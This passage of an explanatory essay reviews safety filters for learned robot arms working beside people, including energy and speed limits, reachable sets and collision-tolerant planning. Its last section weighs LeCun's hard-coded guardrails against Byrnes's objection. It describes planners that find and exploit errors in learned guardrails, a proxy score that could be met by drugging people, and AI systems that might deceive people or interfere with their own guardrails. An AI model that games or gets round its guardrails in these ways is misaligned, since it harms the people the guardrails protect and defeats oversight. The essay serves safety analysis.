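Thumm and Althoff tested the shield only in simulation, replaying a recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench. When the arm had to reach random targets, the unshielded policy caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of attempts and the shielded one caused none. Both reached the target about 65% of the time. About 10% of the shielded attempts ended with the recorded person walking into the stationary arm, and the other 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

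In a harder test, the person stood on the direct route to the target. The unshielded policy hit the person in nearly every early attempt and in about 25% of attempts late in training. Only the shielded policy learned to get past the person. Each collision ended an attempt, so the shield also gave the policy more chance to practise the rest of the route. Thumm and Althoff tried giving the unshielded policy a large penalty for collisions, but this did not help.

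### Contact that is too weak to hurt

A filter that forbids any contact with a moving arm can slow down work close to people. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues extended the shield to power and force limiting, which permits harmless contact, in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Their SARA shield limits the robot's kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 mv^2$, where $m$ is the mass that the arm effectively brings to the contact. In one of their collision tests, $m$ was about 4.3 kilograms. The table converts some of their energy limits into speeds for that mass.

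| Contact | Energy limit (joules) | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt part against a hand | 0.49 | 48 cm/s |
| Edge against a hand that can move away | 0.375 | 42 cm/s |
| Blunt part against the face | 0.11 | 23 cm/s |
| Edge against a hand trapped on a surface | 0.02 | 10 cm/s |

If the arm is carrying a bracket with an exposed edge, it may touch a person's free hand at up to 42 centimetres per second, but it must slow to 10 wherever it could pin her hand against the fixture. The shield uses reachable sets to tell these cases apart. It rules out trapping if her hand can't reach the surface, if the space between the robot and the surface is wider than her hand, or if the robot is moving away from the surface. Otherwise it applies the stricter limit.

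To compare safety methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path under each one, as a share of the distance it would have covered without any.

| Method | Progress |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 metres of the robot's base | 6.8% |
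| Never exceed 25 cm/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that avoids contact | 59.2% |
| Allow contact, but treat every contact as a possible trap | 82.3% |
| Allow contact, with separate limits for trapped and free body parts | 92.6% |

On a real arm with people beside it, SARA shield achieved 93.7% and last-moment stopping achieved 55.9%. The measured forces never exceeded the limits in the trapping tests. A fixed speed cap of 25 centimetres per second was slower than SARA shield and, for sharp tools, less safe. At that speed, a 4.3-kilogram arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for trapping a hand with an edge.

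### Filters around imitated and factory motions

Many newer robots learn by imitating demonstrations, and a safety filter can push them into situations that no demonstration covered. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* with a filter that slows or stops the robot but keeps it on its intended path. The policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles, not speed, so they still resemble the demonstrations when the robot slows down.

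They tested this on a real Franka arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, or fed someone with a fork. Without the filter, the arm broke the safety limits in 56% of time steps on average. A violation means the arm was moving too fast for a contact that was possible at the time, not that it hit someone. With the filter there were no violations, and average task success was 80%, compared with 79% without it. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

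On the sorting task, a filter that steered the arm away from the person succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 80% for braking on the path. But to prepare for braking, the software had to convert the policy's actions into smooth joint movements, which lowered success in simulation. The usual controller, with no protection, completed 91% of tasks. With the conversion and no filter, success fell to 70%, and turning the filter on made almost no further difference.

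*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory deployment that relied partly on the layout of the workplace for safety. The robot's peak energy near people was 0.295 joules, 60% of the limit for blunt contact with a hand. This was well above the 0.11 joules allowed for the face, but the robot worked below head height. Meeting the face limit would require it to move about 39% more slowly.

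Filters that depend on a camera's estimate of a hazard can be much less reliable. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, enclosed a simulated arm's gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and used a filter to keep these out of a region fitted around the hazard from camera data. Collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3%, and the share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. This large improvement required no retraining, but the remaining collision rate is too high for a worker to rely on the filter.

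### A planner that accepts gentle collisions

Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, put the choice between avoidance and gentle contact inside the planner. At every step, the plan must either stay clear of everywhere the person could be or keep the impact below a limit:

$$\Omega=\frac{(e+1)\,\lVert v_R-v_H\rVert}{1/m_R+1/m_H}\le\Omega_{\max}$$

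Here $v_R$ and $v_H$ are the velocities of the robot and the person, $m_R$ and $m_H$ are their masses, and $e$ measures how strongly they rebound. These conditions are constraints on the plan, so no saving in time can outweigh them.

The MIT researchers tested the planner on a robot that helps someone put on a sleeve. The armhole is narrow, so the gripper has to stay close to the person's arm, and a planner that must avoid every possible collision may freeze. Li and colleagues' planner can continue if any contact would be gentle. They report significantly higher efficiency without a loss of safety, both in dressing and in a simulated reaching task.

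The planner learns how the person's hand responds to the robot and surrounds each forecast with ellipsoids that should contain the hand's true position and velocity. Every plan has to end with the robot at rest. If the planner finds no acceptable plan, the robot makes a safety stop. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, but it covers the whole time the robot operates rather than each step separately.

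Unlike a reachable set based only on top speed, these ellipsoids depend on the assumptions that the person always responds in the same way to the same positions and that her movements stay smooth even during contact. A worker who occasionally drops a bracket would break the first assumption. The impact limit also depends on her predicted velocity. If the gripper follows her hand at 90 centimetres per second while the hand retreats at the same speed, the predicted impact is zero. If she stops, the difference in speed becomes 90 centimetres per second, so the plan is safe only if the ellipsoid for her velocity includes that possibility.

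### What the guarantees assume

A proof that a filter works holds only if its assumptions about the person, the sensors and the robot are true. The original shield assumes that people's joints move no faster than 2 metres per second, while SARA shield assumes 1.6, although both papers cite the same standard. During the example arm's 0.4-second stop, a joint would travel 16 centimetres further at the higher speed. Li and colleagues note that people can move an order of magnitude faster than robots. If the worker's hand moved at 3 metres per second, the 1.15-metre distance in the example would be 40 centimetres too short.

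SARA shield also assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact. It limits the robot's energy, so it can't prevent an injury when someone swings their arm into a stationary tool.

The sensors must locate the worker within a known error and delay. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, which few factories have around every machine. If the robot's arm hides her hand from a camera, the filter has to treat the hidden space as occupied or stop the robot, because treating the space as empty could allow a movement that hits her.

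The robot must also stop the way its model predicts, so the model has to include whatever the robot is holding. Suppose the software limits a 4.3-kilogram arm to 0.49 joules of kinetic energy but omits a 2-kilogram load. At the highest speed the software allows, the arm and load together have 0.72 joules.

The tool's shape can matter more than its weight. Römer and colleagues set the limit for the feeding fork at 0.001 joules to protect the eye, less than a hundredth of the limit for a blunt part against the face. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds stored elastic energy and gravity to the list of hazards, and notes that acceptable limits depend on the person, with a premature infant's head as an extreme case. Stopping doesn't make every robot safe, because the gripper can still drop a heavy bracket on the worker's foot.

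Even the energy limits are uncertain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) criticises earlier reviews for often taking safety limits as given instead of examining how modelling choices affect them. SARA shield's table, for example, permits 2.0 joules when a wedge strikes a free hand but only 0.49 joules for a blunt object. The blunt figure comes from the robot safety standard and the wedge figure from a separate skin-injury study, so they probably don't measure the same harm, and a cautious engineer would use the lower figure.

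These assumptions are still easier to defend than a forecast, and the search can't exploit a speed bound that is the same for every plan. But it can exploit errors in the robot model. If a fully stretched arm takes longer to stop than the model predicts, the filter lets stretched movements run faster than it should, and a time-minimising planner may favour them as a result.

### Leaning on the filter

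A filter stops a planner from breaking the limit but doesn't make it keep a margin. With a working filter, a late worker usually causes a stop rather than an injury. If the cost function counts only time, it counts her lateness only as the length of the stop.

Suppose each stop loses one second. With a conflict penalty of one second, the earlier waiting-time calculation has the arm wait 0.23 seconds and find her hands still there on 23% of cycles. The filter would then have to stop the arm about 230 times in a shift of a thousand brackets. This would still be faster, losing an average of 0.45 seconds per bracket instead of the 0.94 lost by waiting long enough to make stops rare. If the engineers also keep the 100-second conflict penalty in the cost function, the filter has to act only about once a shift. A weighted penalty therefore remains useful for ordinary behaviour even when a filter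 provides the protection.

At each of the 230 stops, an arm brakes sharply near the worker's hands. The original shield let the joints decelerate at 10 radians per second squared, five times the limit for normal movement. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that such interventions can be uncomfortable for people, hard on the robot and slow to recover from.

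A penalty can discourage the policy from triggering the filter, but its weight is hard to choose. In a benchmark task, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff found that a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the policy triggered the filter. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy learned to put avoiding the filter above everything else, and its performance fell drastically. They instead check the policy's whole action before the robot begins it, rather than only the next few milliseconds. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, the software replaces it with another that passes the check, or with a nearby safe one. They report few interventions and no safety violations with this method.

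Training a policy with its safety filter running can also reduce needless stops. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible, a policy trained behind it converges to the one with the highest task reward that the safety limit allows. That policy can still brake hard beside people whenever doing so saves time. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and its policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because training includes the consequences of those overrides.

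*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained with a safety filter can come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it. This is harmless while the filter is running, but a technician who switches it off to investigate a nuisance stop may be standing beside a robot that may not have learned to avoid people by itself.

### Would LeCun's guardrails hold?

LeCun argues that a system that chooses every action by minimising its cost subject to guardrails must respect those guardrails. Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests only makes refusal more likely, and an unusual prompt may still lead it to comply. A planner with hard-wired guardrails would apply them to every plan it considers, and no prompt could remove them. Engineers could also inspect the guardrails and test them separately from the rest of the system.

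This argument works only if the guardrails are hard constraints. If a guardrail were just a weighted term, like the hard-wired costs in LeCun's 2022 formula, the planner would override it when saving time became valuable enough.

Byrnes's objection applies even to a strict constraint. Someone has to specify what the guardrail measures, and for a broad aim such as treating people well, nobody knows how. Byrnes considers a score trained on human ratings of how content people look in video, which a planner could satisfy by keeping people drugged and grateful. Because the planner searches for plans that score well, it would also tend to find situations where the score is wrong. The guardrail is supposed to stay fixed, but if it depends on the world model's learned features, those features may change as the model learns.

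None of the features that V-JEPA 2-AC predicts is labelled as the position of the worker's hands. To enforce a 20-centimetre rule inside that planner, engineers would have to train another network to use those features to estimate the distance to the hands. The planner would then test thousands of action sequences against the estimate and could exploit its errors, as the planners did in the experiments by Tian and colleagues.

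The robot filters support LeCun on one important point, because they kept learned policies within strict limits even though nobody could predict what those policies would propose. But the successful filters used distances, speeds and energies from separate sensors and mechanical models, not the policy's own features. They also had a safe fallback, since an arm can usually stop. A car on a motorway or a robot supporting a patient may have no safe fallback.

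The evidence favours Byrnes more when the filter has learned components. *FAITH* (2026) keeps safety out of the task reward and leaves it to a learned filter, much as LeCun would separate the task from the guardrails. The paper proves a result for an ideal filter but states that its learned filter only approximates the ideal, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the deployed robot is safe.

One possible defence is to make the planner avoid unfamiliar plans, because a learned guardrail is most likely to be wrong about them. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to severely limit a system's ability to learn new things. Two robot results are consistent with this view. Römer and colleagues' arm did better when the filter kept it on familiar paths. Boney and colleagues penalised a simulated runner for unfamiliar plans, and it stopped improving after about ten episodes.

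No robot experiment described here tests the broadest part of the dispute, which concerns systems that could deceive people or interfere with their own guardrails. The arm at the fixture can do neither. The filters also don't address harms that have no agreed measurement. A separation limit can keep the gripper away from the worker's hands, but it doesn't address her fear of the arm or a quota that is too high.
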